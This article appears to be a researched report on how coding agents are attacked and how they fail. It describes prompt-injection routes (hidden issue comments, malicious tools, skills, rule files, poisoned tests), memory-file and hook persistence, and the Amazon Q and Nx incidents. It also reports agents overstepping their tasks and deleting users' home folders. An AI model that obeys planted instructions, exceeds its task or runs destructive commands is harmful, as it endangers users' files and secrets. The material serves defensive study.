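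In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out their edited documents. When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, scores fell by a further six points on average, though GPT-5.4 lost about three. An agent that changes only the relevant lines should in theory do better, but the models often wrote files out themselves instead of making the change with a program. The researchers acknowledge that their harness was basic. Claude Code's exact-match editing tool might protect documents better, but they did not test it.

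The tasks were also harder than much everyday editing, because models had to reorganise whole documents and nobody checked the results between steps. Current models probably lose less, since the newest ones tested date from early 2026 and scores had risen from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

Python was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 kept Python files essentially intact through all 20 edits, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 11 of the 52 fields. This is good news for people who use coding agents only on code. But software projects also contain documentation, configuration and data, and passing tests may not catch a changed number in a file they don't read.

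## How hostile text and code turn an agent against its user's files

The deletions described so far were accidents, but an attacker can cause the same deletions on purpose by putting text where the agent will read it or code where the agent will run it. The attacker does not need an account on the user's machine, because the agent already has the user's permissions.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

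Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in the same input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, writes that current defences try to separate instructions from data in a technology that does not distinguish between them. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

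The harness's source labels and training models to give less weight to web pages and tool output both help, but neither is reliable. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), attackers who adapt to a particular model routinely achieve success rates close to 100%, even against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible if a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof doesn't rule out a low failure rate.

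Whether a text is hostile often depends on who wrote it and whose agent it addresses, as well as on its wording. A project that tells its own agent to skip certain bug reports is configuring it, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden instructions to agents. Their classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 were. To identify those, the researchers had to check who had written each text and whose agent it addressed, which an agent in the middle of a task may be unable to do.

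Separating instructions from data would not stop every attack either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead even an agent that ignores all outside instructions. For example, if a log file lists the wrong folder as temporary, an agent clearing out temporary folders may delete that folder.

A successful prompt injection makes a chatbot without tools give a bad answer, but it can make a coding agent change or delete anything the agent's user can, unless something outside the model prevents it.

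### Four routes, tested on one agent

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) distinguish four ways to attack a coding agent. They combined 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or overwriting stored credentials, with ordinary bug-fixing tasks, and tried each goal in all four ways. The agent was mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that can run any shell command. It used GPT-5.6 Luna and ran without supervision.

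| Route | What the attacker controls | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | A sentence in the task description | 97.65% |
| Malicious tool | A tool that does more than its description says | 100% |
| Malicious script on the machine | The script, and a sentence in the task that calls it a required check | 100% |
| Poisoned repository | Code that runs with the project's tests or when a program loads the project | 100% |

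The set-up partly explains these extreme rates. Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model, the harness had no approval prompts or sandbox, and the injected text was in the user's task description, which a model has good reason to trust. Some goals were also fairly mild, such as reading a harmless system setting.

The agent fixed about as many bugs when it was under attack (74%) as when it wasn't (71%), so a user who checked only whether the bug was fixed would usually have had no reason to look further.

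### Text in the task or on a page

In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with the Gemini CLI project on GitHub. It contained a comment that GitHub does not display on the page but includes in the raw text, which the project's agent for finding duplicate reports received. The comment told the agent to copy a secret access token to a place where a later step could reveal it.

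Nakibly and Babo found this case by scanning 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text. They confirmed 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and found four more in the README files of two million popular projects. Of the 43, 19 tried to steal secrets and 16 tried to make the agent work for the attacker. One account planted the same bait in eleven of its own projects, asking any agent that took up the task to star all of the account's projects.

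When the researchers replayed the attacks offline with five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but it carried out none after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

Attacks of this kind are therefore rare on GitHub, and many target agents that projects run on servers, not on personal computers. But the count covers only hidden text on GitHub, and attacks can also be visible or appear elsewhere.

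An injection can look like an ordinary feature request instead of a system message. The owner of a small Discord game has an agent implement the features that players request. One request for a new command included hidden instructions to make the command also award the requester a million points and to keep this secret during review. An agent that treats each request as a specification could build the hidden part too.

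Hidden text can also be a problem on the user's own machine. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledged in its bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of its coding tools could run commands such as `find` on a malicious file without asking the user. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands.

### Tools that do more than they describe

Users can give an agent extra tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs. The model receives each tool's name and description but usually not its code.

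One of the tools Joos and Pradel built, `validate_patch`, checks whether a proposed code change is well formed, as stated in its description. It also deletes a system file containing group passwords. The agent called the tool to check its work before finishing and got back the expected result.

Calling the tool was sensible, and nothing in the conversation showed the deletion. Telling the model never to delete files would not have helped, because it did not request a deletion. Deleting that file requires root access, which the agent had in the test, but a similar tool could delete a user's documents without it.

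### Skills, scripts and rule files

A skill is a document that gives an agent instructions for a particular kind of work, sometimes with scripts to run. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SkillGate* that users can install a skill from a public registry with a single command and no real security screening. The agent then loads the skill whenever it seems relevant and treats its contents as guidance.

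One example is a malicious skill that claims to help with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Most of the document is legitimate, but it includes an instruction to begin with a "health check" that reads the user's private SSH key and sends it to the attacker. Conventional security scanners look for malicious code and can miss an instruction written in ordinary English.

In February 2026, security researchers reportedly found 1,184 malicious packages, about a fifth of those listed, in ClawHub, a registry of skills for OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues cite another count of just over 300 on ClawHub and similar sites. Both counts are high enough that a user should not treat a listing as evidence of safety.

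Rule files work in a similar way but come with a project. Many repositories contain a file named `AGENTS.md` with instructions for agents on how to build the software and which conventions to follow. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer asks for a function to be renamed, and a rule requires the agent to upload an unrelated archive to another computer first. An agent could do both and pass every test of the renamed function. The upload command would look normal in a project that publishes its files that way, so a reviewer has to ask whether the task needs it.

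Attackers can also make the harmful rule hard to recognise. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) uses an automated search to write text that makes an agent ask for software packages that do not exist. An attacker could then publish malware under those names. The best available injection detectors did not reliably identify the altered rule files.

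### Repositories whose tests run the attacker's code

Running a project's tests means running code that its contributors wrote. If a contributor is an attacker, or an attacker has taken over a contributor's account, `npm test` can run malicious code. The model may have made no error, since the user asked it to run the tests and a person typing the same command would have had the same result.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 20 real projects and hid code in each that would send a planted secret to a server they controlled. They then gave Codex, with GPT-5.4, four kinds of task across 1,920 runs. Codex could run anything without approval.

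| Task | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent also warned the user or refused less often when running tests. Among runs in which it had read the poisoned file, it did so in 35.7% of installations but only 11.3% of test runs. In one project, Codex flagged a suspicious command in the installation settings before running it. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read the poisoned test file and kept rerunning the tests to get them to pass.

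Written security rules made the agent raise more alarms but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Somewhat fewer attacks succeeded when requests were very terse. In the case Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent had done less work and stopped before it reached the malicious test.

These rates are well below the 100% that Joos and Pradel measured for poisoned repositories. One likely reason is that an agent fixing a bug may never run the test file that Zhu and colleagues poisoned. Their study measured only theft, but code that can read and send a secret could also delete a folder.

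Hostile code can sometimes do harm without the agent running any tests. OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that Amazon Q automatically ran commands from a project's configuration files without the user's consent, so a malicious repository could steal cloud credentials. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* directs users to corrected versions and offers no workaround for the old ones.

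### Changes that outlast the session

Closing an agent ends the conversation but leaves every file it has changed. Some of those files can give an attacker another chance later.

| File | When it takes effect | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shell startup file, such as `~/.zshrc` | Whenever a new shell opens | Commands that run again with the user's permissions |
| List of accepted login keys, `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` | When someone connects to the machine remotely | A login as the user, if the machine accepts remote connections |
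| Agent's instruction or memory file, such as `CLAUDE.md` | When the agent loads it, often at the start of a session | Text that the model treats as standing guidance |
| Agent's settings | When the harness starts or reaches a set point | Commands that the harness runs by itself, or weaker permission checks |

An attack through the agent's instruction file can persist after its source is removed. A user who deletes a malicious skill may still have a sentence from it in `CLAUDE.md`, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the agent has no way to tell that sentence from one the user wrote.

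*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test of whether hostile text can affect an agent after the conversation that introduced it has ended. The researchers plant the text, restart the agent to clear the conversation, and then begin a harmless one to see whether the text still affects the agent's behaviour. When an attacker has added a section to the memory file, the agent treats it as its own earlier notes. The file is plain text, and nothing checks it for tampering.

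Settings files are more dangerous in one respect, because the harness acts on them without involving the model. A hook, for example, is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes an earlier exploit in which a malicious npm package changed both the agent's memory files and a hook. The changes carried over to every project and survived reboots.

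Criminals used this method in May 2026, when the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which also hit TanStack, compromised about 323 npm packages. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the malware added a startup hook to Claude Code's settings and a VS Code task that ran when the user opened the folder. Both restarted the program that stole credentials and looked for other repositories to infect. Ordinary code did all of this without fooling a model. Clearing the agent's conversation history would not have removed the malware, so a victim had to inspect the hooks, editor tasks and other startup files.

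Blocking every change to shell startup files and agent instruction files would also block legitimate work. For example, an agent that installs a tool may need to add the tool's folder to a shell startup file, while an agent correcting a README has no reason to change that file. A sandbox that confines writes to the project protects startup files such as `~/.zshrc`, but it may still allow changes to an instruction file inside the project.

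### The wiping instruction in Amazon Q

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its Amazon Q extension for VS Code that contained an attacker's instruction to wipe the user's system. Two AWS bulletins and Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, which traces the changes on GitHub, give the main steps:

1. The attacker submitted a proposed change that made Amazon's automated build system reveal a key to the code repository. AWS (2025) explains that the build ran the submitted code, which extracted the key from memory.
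2. On July 13, the attacker used this access to add a file that started Amazon Q with every tool approved in advance and no questions to the user. The instruction in it told the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources.
3. About 20 minutes later, a second change made the packaging script fetch this file, but only when building a public release. Test builds would not contain it.
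4. On July 17, Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0.
5. Amazon then removed the malicious change and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after 1.84.0.

The wiping instruction that a hacker planted in the Amazon Q extension never ran. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a syntax error in the malicious code and says that no customer's system changed. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story on July 23, reports that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage.

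SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that is the total since its launch, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

The hacker said they submitted the first change in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity in the repository that month from the account that later planted the instruction. The hacker may have used another account.

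Because of the syntax error, nobody learned whether the model would have obeyed. The attacker asked the user's own agent to find and delete files instead of writing a program to do it, so the model could have stopped the attack by refusing. The attacker still got the instruction through Amazon's release process and onto the machines of users who had good reason to trust the extension.

### How often injected text succeeds against commercial agents

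Anthropic commissioned one of the most direct comparisons of commercial coding agents. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts for each model and permission mode, on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results:

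| Model and harness | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Automatic reviewer | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | Full access | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

In Codex, the automatic reviewer cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. But the Claude models did better without a reviewer than Sol did with one, so most of the gap between the products probably comes from the models.

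The zeros are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would provide, because the ten runs of a scenario are likely to turn out alike. If the attempts were independent, no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If the ten runs always turned out alike, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the true rate could be up to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not any model in the table. Real attackers can keep adjusting their text until it works on the model their victims use.

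Both products used the same browser integration, which Trajectory Labs built as a thin layer over Chrome's ordinary functions. The integration lacked the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so the results of the comparison might differ with those protections. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

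Independent studies found higher rates, but with older models. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) found that standard prompt injection succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% of the time against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Code, but it also completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 70% for Codex. When the hostile text was in the agent's standing instruction file, the success rate rose to 63.3% for Codex and fell to 13.3% for Claude Code.

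Zhu and colleagues also found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the combinations they tested, though their attacks used poisoned code. The studies' results are therefore consistent with Trajectory Labs' finding that Claude Code resists attacks better than Codex, but they cannot confirm that the newest Claude models have a rate near zero.

*CARI* (2026) tested attacks that reach an agent while it is working. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts against Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. These commercial harnesses gave some protection, since the attacks succeeded in 84.7% and 98% of attempts, respectively, when the same two models ran in mini-swe-agent.

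The average combines very different success rates for different goals. Neither commercial agent ever added an attacker's login key, but both installed an untrusted package in at least 93% of attempts, and such a package can contain code that adds the key itself. The attacks with the highest failure rates contained openly suspicious commands or file paths, so the agents may have been reacting to the wording rather than the danger.

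## The two risks compared, and where they combine

People sometimes describe a coding agent as `curl | sh` with a language model at the other end. Both send text from a remote machine to a shell that has the user's permissions, but the text is written at different times and run with very different frequency.

| Question | One-line installer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the commands? | The vendor, or someone who has taken over its page or server | The model, in response to the user's request and everything else it reads |
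| Do the commands exist before the user agrees? | Yes | Mostly no |
| Does everyone get the same ones? | Normally, though a server can send different scripts to different people | No, they vary with the project, the conversation and chance |
| Can anyone hash, sign or audit them in advance? | Yes, if the user saves the script and has something to compare it with | No, only one command at a time, just before it runs |
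| How often does the risk recur? | At installation and at each update | At every command |
| Does harm need an attacker? | Usually | No |
| Who answers for it? | The vendor | The user, the maker of the harness and the maker of the model may all share the blame |

### A few decisions or a continuing one

Someone who pastes an install command makes one decision about an existing script, which other people can vouch for. If 10,000 people ran the same script yesterday without trouble, it will probably work today, and one careful customer can warn everyone else, as happened at Codecov.

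An agent's command may never have run anywhere before, because the model generates it for one project on one machine. The same request can produce different commands the next time, so nobody can publish a checksum for them in advance. A user can verify the harness and choose a particular model, but that only establishes which software will generate the commands.

This makes it hard to set limits in advance. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for agents, points out that a fixed policy has to be in place before the agent decides what to run. In its example, `npm install` needs internet access and permission to write to the folder for downloaded packages, but the tests that follow should not keep that access. A single rule for the whole session either blocks the installation or gives the tests too much access.

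Users of agents also make far fewer decisions than the agents do. The Claude Code sessions collected for *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests from real agent use, averaged 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 user messages, or about nine tool calls per message. Unless the harness prompts for approval, the user approves a series of actions with each message before the model has chosen them.

Responsibility is also harder to settle for an agent accident than for a bad install, where investigators can look for the altered script and the vendor can explain how it got there. Zhong and colleagues found that agent accidents often have more than one cause, so several parties may share the blame.

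### The chance of at least one harmful command

Suppose each command has the same small chance, p, of doing harm. The chance that one command is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n commands in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful command is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p and the numbers of installs and updates below are invented. Nobody has measured p for ordinary users. OpenAI's rates of severity-3 behaviour are per task, not per command.

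| Example | n in a year | p | Chance of at least one harmful command or install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commands | 75,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 53% |
| Installs | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Agent commands, with a safer agent | 75,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 7% |
| Agent commands, with shorter sessions | 25,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 23% |
| Installs, with weekly updates to all 20 programs | 1,060 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

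The figure of 75,000 commands a year, or 300 on each of 250 working days, is high but not absurd. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. The sessions contained 2 million tool calls, and more than 45% of those were shell commands. That is about 50 shell commands per session, so a programmer would reach 300 with six such sessions a day.

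These programmers are early adopters, and other agents run fewer commands. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects 28.5 million tool calls by agents that GitHub users run in the cloud. Sessions average 45.6 calls, 37.4% of them for working with a shell. That is about 17 per session, which at the same six sessions a day gives the 25,500 in the table.

Using the same p for an install as for an agent's command is a simplification. An installer contains many commands, which raises its risk, but a popular one has been tested far more than anything an agent writes, which lowers it. Even if an install were 100 times as risky as an agent's command, 20 installs would carry a risk of only about 2%. Updates add more risk than the original installs, because a program that updates itself every week gives its vendor, or an intruder, 52 more chances a year to change what runs.

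### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats commands as independent, but an agent that has misunderstood a task may issue several harmful ones in a row. With the invented figures, an agent issues 0.75 harmful commands a year on average. If they always came in groups of ten, there would be 0.075 groups a year on average, and the chance of at least one harmful command in a year would fall from 53% to about 7%. The average number of harmful commands would stay the same, but they would affect fewer people.

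Experiments also suggest that agents' failures are consistent. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) ran each test ten times on each agent. In 56 of the 72 combinations of agent and test, all ten runs had the same outcome. An agent with a blind spot for a particular situation will probably fail there every time, while another agent may never fail there.

Harms also differ in size. An agent's bad command may overwrite a file that the user can restore from Git in a minute, while a malicious installer may steal the keys to a company's servers. In the base example, the agent causes 3,750 times as many harmful events as the installs, so the expected losses would be equal if a bad install did 3,750 times as much damage as a bad command. The difference could be that large if the install exposed a production key and the command only destroyed a draft.

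Finally, the formula describes one person, but a compromised installer can affect thousands of people on the same afternoon. Agent accidents are usually more spread out, though they are not fully independent, because millions of people may use the same model. In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 Sol had their `$HOME` deleted within a short time, without any attacker.

A very small risk per command can become substantial over a year of frequent use, while the risk from a few installs does not add up in the same way. The calculation cannot show which practice causes more damage overall.

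### How far the comparison with `curl | sh` holds

The comparison fits an agent that runs without checks. Red Sky Alliance's *Don't Pipe an LLM Raw into /bin/bash* describes an early example. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote a few hundred lines of Python that passed commands from Claude to bash, a set-up he called "very reckless". He asked the agent to open a secure connection from his laptop to his desktop. He expected it to find the desktop and stop, but it went on to examine the system and start a software update, which it botched.

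Trust in the vendor, the usual defence of one-line installers, does not protect users from a coding agent's mistakes. Trusting Anthropic to be honest is a reasonable basis for running its installer, but Claude's next command could still be wrong. Shlegeris's case involved neither a dishonest vendor nor an intruder.

Monperrus calls the risk from agents "qualitatively different" and gives three reasons. Two are sound: an agent runs dozens of commands without a person reviewing each one, and a hostile README can influence which commands it chooses. Whoever controls an installer decides what it does, but almost anyone whose text an agent reads can try to influence the agent. The other reason, that an agent acts with the developer's credentials and permissions, applies equally to a piped script.

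The comparison also understates some advantages of agents. A script follows its instructions even if a folder it expects is missing, unless its author planned for that. An agent can check the folder first, notice an error and change its plan. The model can also refuse an instruction that looks malicious, which `sh` never does. The harness can hold a command for inspection before it runs and log it afterwards.

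An agent in full-access mode can reach the same things as a script run with `curl | sh`. In other respects, using the agent is more like giving someone the keyboard all day. That person usually means well, but sometimes misreads the screen and may follow instructions left by strangers.

### When the agent arrives through a compromised channel

People often install the agents themselves with a one-line installer, so they rely on that whole chain of trust before the model writes anything. Agents also get extensions and plugins from marketplaces, and attackers can use those marketplaces in the same way.

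On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The attack affected Windows and macOS users who installed or updated to version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 through Cursor during that time, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's own channels were safe. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, which can let an outsider connect to the machine.

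The attacker's code did not need the model, but posing as a coding agent may have helped it avoid suspicion. Users expect an agent to start programs, read files and connect to the internet, so they are less likely to find such activity suspicious.

Pinning should protect plugins better than commands, because a plugin is a fixed text that a reviewer can examine in advance. However, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell that defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Their marketplaces pinned each plugin to a reviewed version by its hash. The agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it.

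### Agents that install what the documentation names

Users often ask coding agents to set up a project. The agent reads the README and runs the install commands in it. If one of those commands is a line such as `curl ... | bash`, the agent may run a one-line installer that the user has never seen.

Agents do not always read such scripts before running them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scrolled through an entire README, which called `install_deps.py` a dependency installer, and then ran the script without opening it. In another test, a project's set-up script secretly scheduled a task to give an attacker remote control of the machine, and all three runs with the same model ended unsafely.

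Bagmar and Saraf tested a wider range of traps. They asked agents to set up Python projects, install their dependencies and check that the main module loaded. The request contained no security advice. They tested nine combinations of harness and model, and counted a trap as avoided only if the agent dealt with it before installing anything harmful.

| Trap in the project | Combinations, out of nine, that avoided it in at least 90% of runs |
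|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as `tranformers` | 9 |
| Plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 5 |
| Untrusted package server at a local address | 1 |
| Untrusted package server at an outside address | 3 |
| Untrusted package server hidden in the list of requirements | 1 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 |
| Error message recommending an unrelated package | 9 |

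The agents were good at noticing bad names and poor at noticing bad sources. One reason is that companies often keep private packages on their own servers, so a README may legitimately tell `pip`, Python's package installer, to use an extra one. An attacker can exploit the way `pip` chooses between servers:

1. The project needs a private package, and the README gives the address of a server that has it.
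2. The same server also offers a fake version 99.0.0 of `pytest`, a popular testing tool.
3. `pip` looks for `pytest` on both the public registry and the extra server.
4. It installs the fake one, because 99.0.0 is the higher version number.

The agent has followed the instructions correctly and requested a real package by its right name.

The harness mattered as much as the model. On an identical project, Claude Opus 4.8 refused the local package server in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. In the runs where it refused, it unpacked the package without installing it and found code that searched for secrets. With the outside server, the pattern reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught the trap in every Copilot run and in none of the Claude Code runs. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to Copilot's security-minded instructions, which they say made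 the model suspicious of an unfamiliar web address.

The models often had the knowledge they needed. When told to check every version for known vulnerabilities, Sonnet 4.6 refused a vulnerable package in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without that instruction. But advice to check names and sources did not make models check versions.

People also make these mistakes. Bagmar and Saraf cite an earlier experiment that recorded 45,334 installations of packages with deliberately misspelled names in two weeks. They argue that a person at least has a moment to notice something odd before pressing Enter, but their tests of agents do not show how often people notice.

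Documentation can also mislead agents when nobody has tampered with it. Some companies publish a file called `llms.txt` that describes their website or product for language models. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that Israeli researchers found 8,265 such files on the sites of large companies and defence contractors. Of these, 120 named packages or web domains that nobody owned. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons, including copying errors, abandoned packages and documentation that a model had invented.

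The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages under them that reported back when run. The first report came within an hour, from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen other machines followed. Records of which program started each installation showed that agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The test does not show how many agents read the files but installed nothing.

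### Package names that models invent

A model can also make up a package name. The install command then normally fails, and the agent tries something else. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and waits for people or agents to install it.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models almost 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

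Churilov checked the registries about six months later and found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, had become real packages. One had carried malware. The contents of most of the others are unknown, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had removed as malware.

If the registered names come up about as often as the rest, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package. That is rare, but agents install packages often enough for the risk to matter. The models in this study had no tools, and an agent that looked up each package first could avoid many of these mistakes.

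A package name invented by a model becomes more dangerous when it appears in instructions that agents follow. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name `react-codeshift` to a batch of 47 model-written skills added to a GitHub project in October 2025. A model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The skills included instructions for agents to run the package with `npx`, which downloads a package and immediately runs it, much like a one-line installer.

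Copies of the skills had spread the name to 237 repositories by January 2026, when Eriksen registered it so that an attacker couldn't. Copying had turned one model's random error into a fixed instruction that many agents received. After the initial burst of downloads that any new package gets from automated scanners, his empty package still got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, though download counts alone cannot prove it.

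### The Nx compromise of August 2025

In the Nx compromise, malicious code from a package registry started the victims' own AI tools. Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installs a week. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives the project's account:

1. An attacker submitted a proposed change to Nx on GitHub with shell commands in its title. An automated check of titles ran the commands.
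2. The attacker used the access this provided to run the project's release process with an altered script, which stole the key for publishing to npm.
3. On August 26, the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages.
4. On each computer that installed one, a script ran automatically, collected secrets and tried to use local AI tools to find more.
5. The script uploaded what it found to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

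The packages lacked the usual record of where they had been built, which helped Nx recognise them as fake. But npm did not require that record, so it installed them. They were available for four hours. Nx is installed about 140,000 times in an average four-hour period, but lockfiles would have kept many projects on older versions.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had their secrets made public. The attacker then used stolen GitHub keys to expose over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. According to SecurityWeek, the malware also added a shutdown command to shell startup files, so opening a new terminal would turn the computer off.

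The AI tools contributed fairly little to the theft. About half the victims had a Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tool installed. The malware started these tools with their approval prompts turned off and told them to list files that might contain secrets. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Other searches failed because logins had expired or the tool looked only in Nx's own folder.

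Wiz found that the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files it helped steal contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, while the whole attack leaked over 2,000. Ordinary code that read access keys and environment variables probably found most of the leaked secrets. The attack used AI tools from 2025, and a current agent would search more competently if it complied with the request.

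The malware was already running as the user and could start the agent just as the user would, so the attack did not need prompt injection. Labelling web pages and tool output as untrusted would not have helped, because the agent received the malicious request as a user instruction. The victim only needed to have an agent installed and logged in, and did not have to be using it at the time.

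## Approval prompts, command filters and automatic reviewers

The Nx malware started its victims' coding agents with approval prompts turned off. Many users turn them off themselves. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 started in full-access mode. In other sessions, the user, a command filter or an automatic reviewer decides which actions go ahead.

### Users approve almost everything

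By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it keeps users from starting a large task and walking away. A developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all about harmless commands.

Answering many approval prompts leads to approval fatigue, a decline in attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and that they watch automated systems less closely when they are busy with something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired or in a hurry, and does not necessarily trust the agent.

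Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans Claude writes before starting work. Plans are rarer and easier to understand than shell commands, which may be why people read them more closely. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the two figures don't measure caution alone.

If nearly all the commands are harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Researchers would have to show users a dangerous command to find out whether they read the prompts.

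### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer.

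The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

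Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked quickly would also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may account for more of the later responses.

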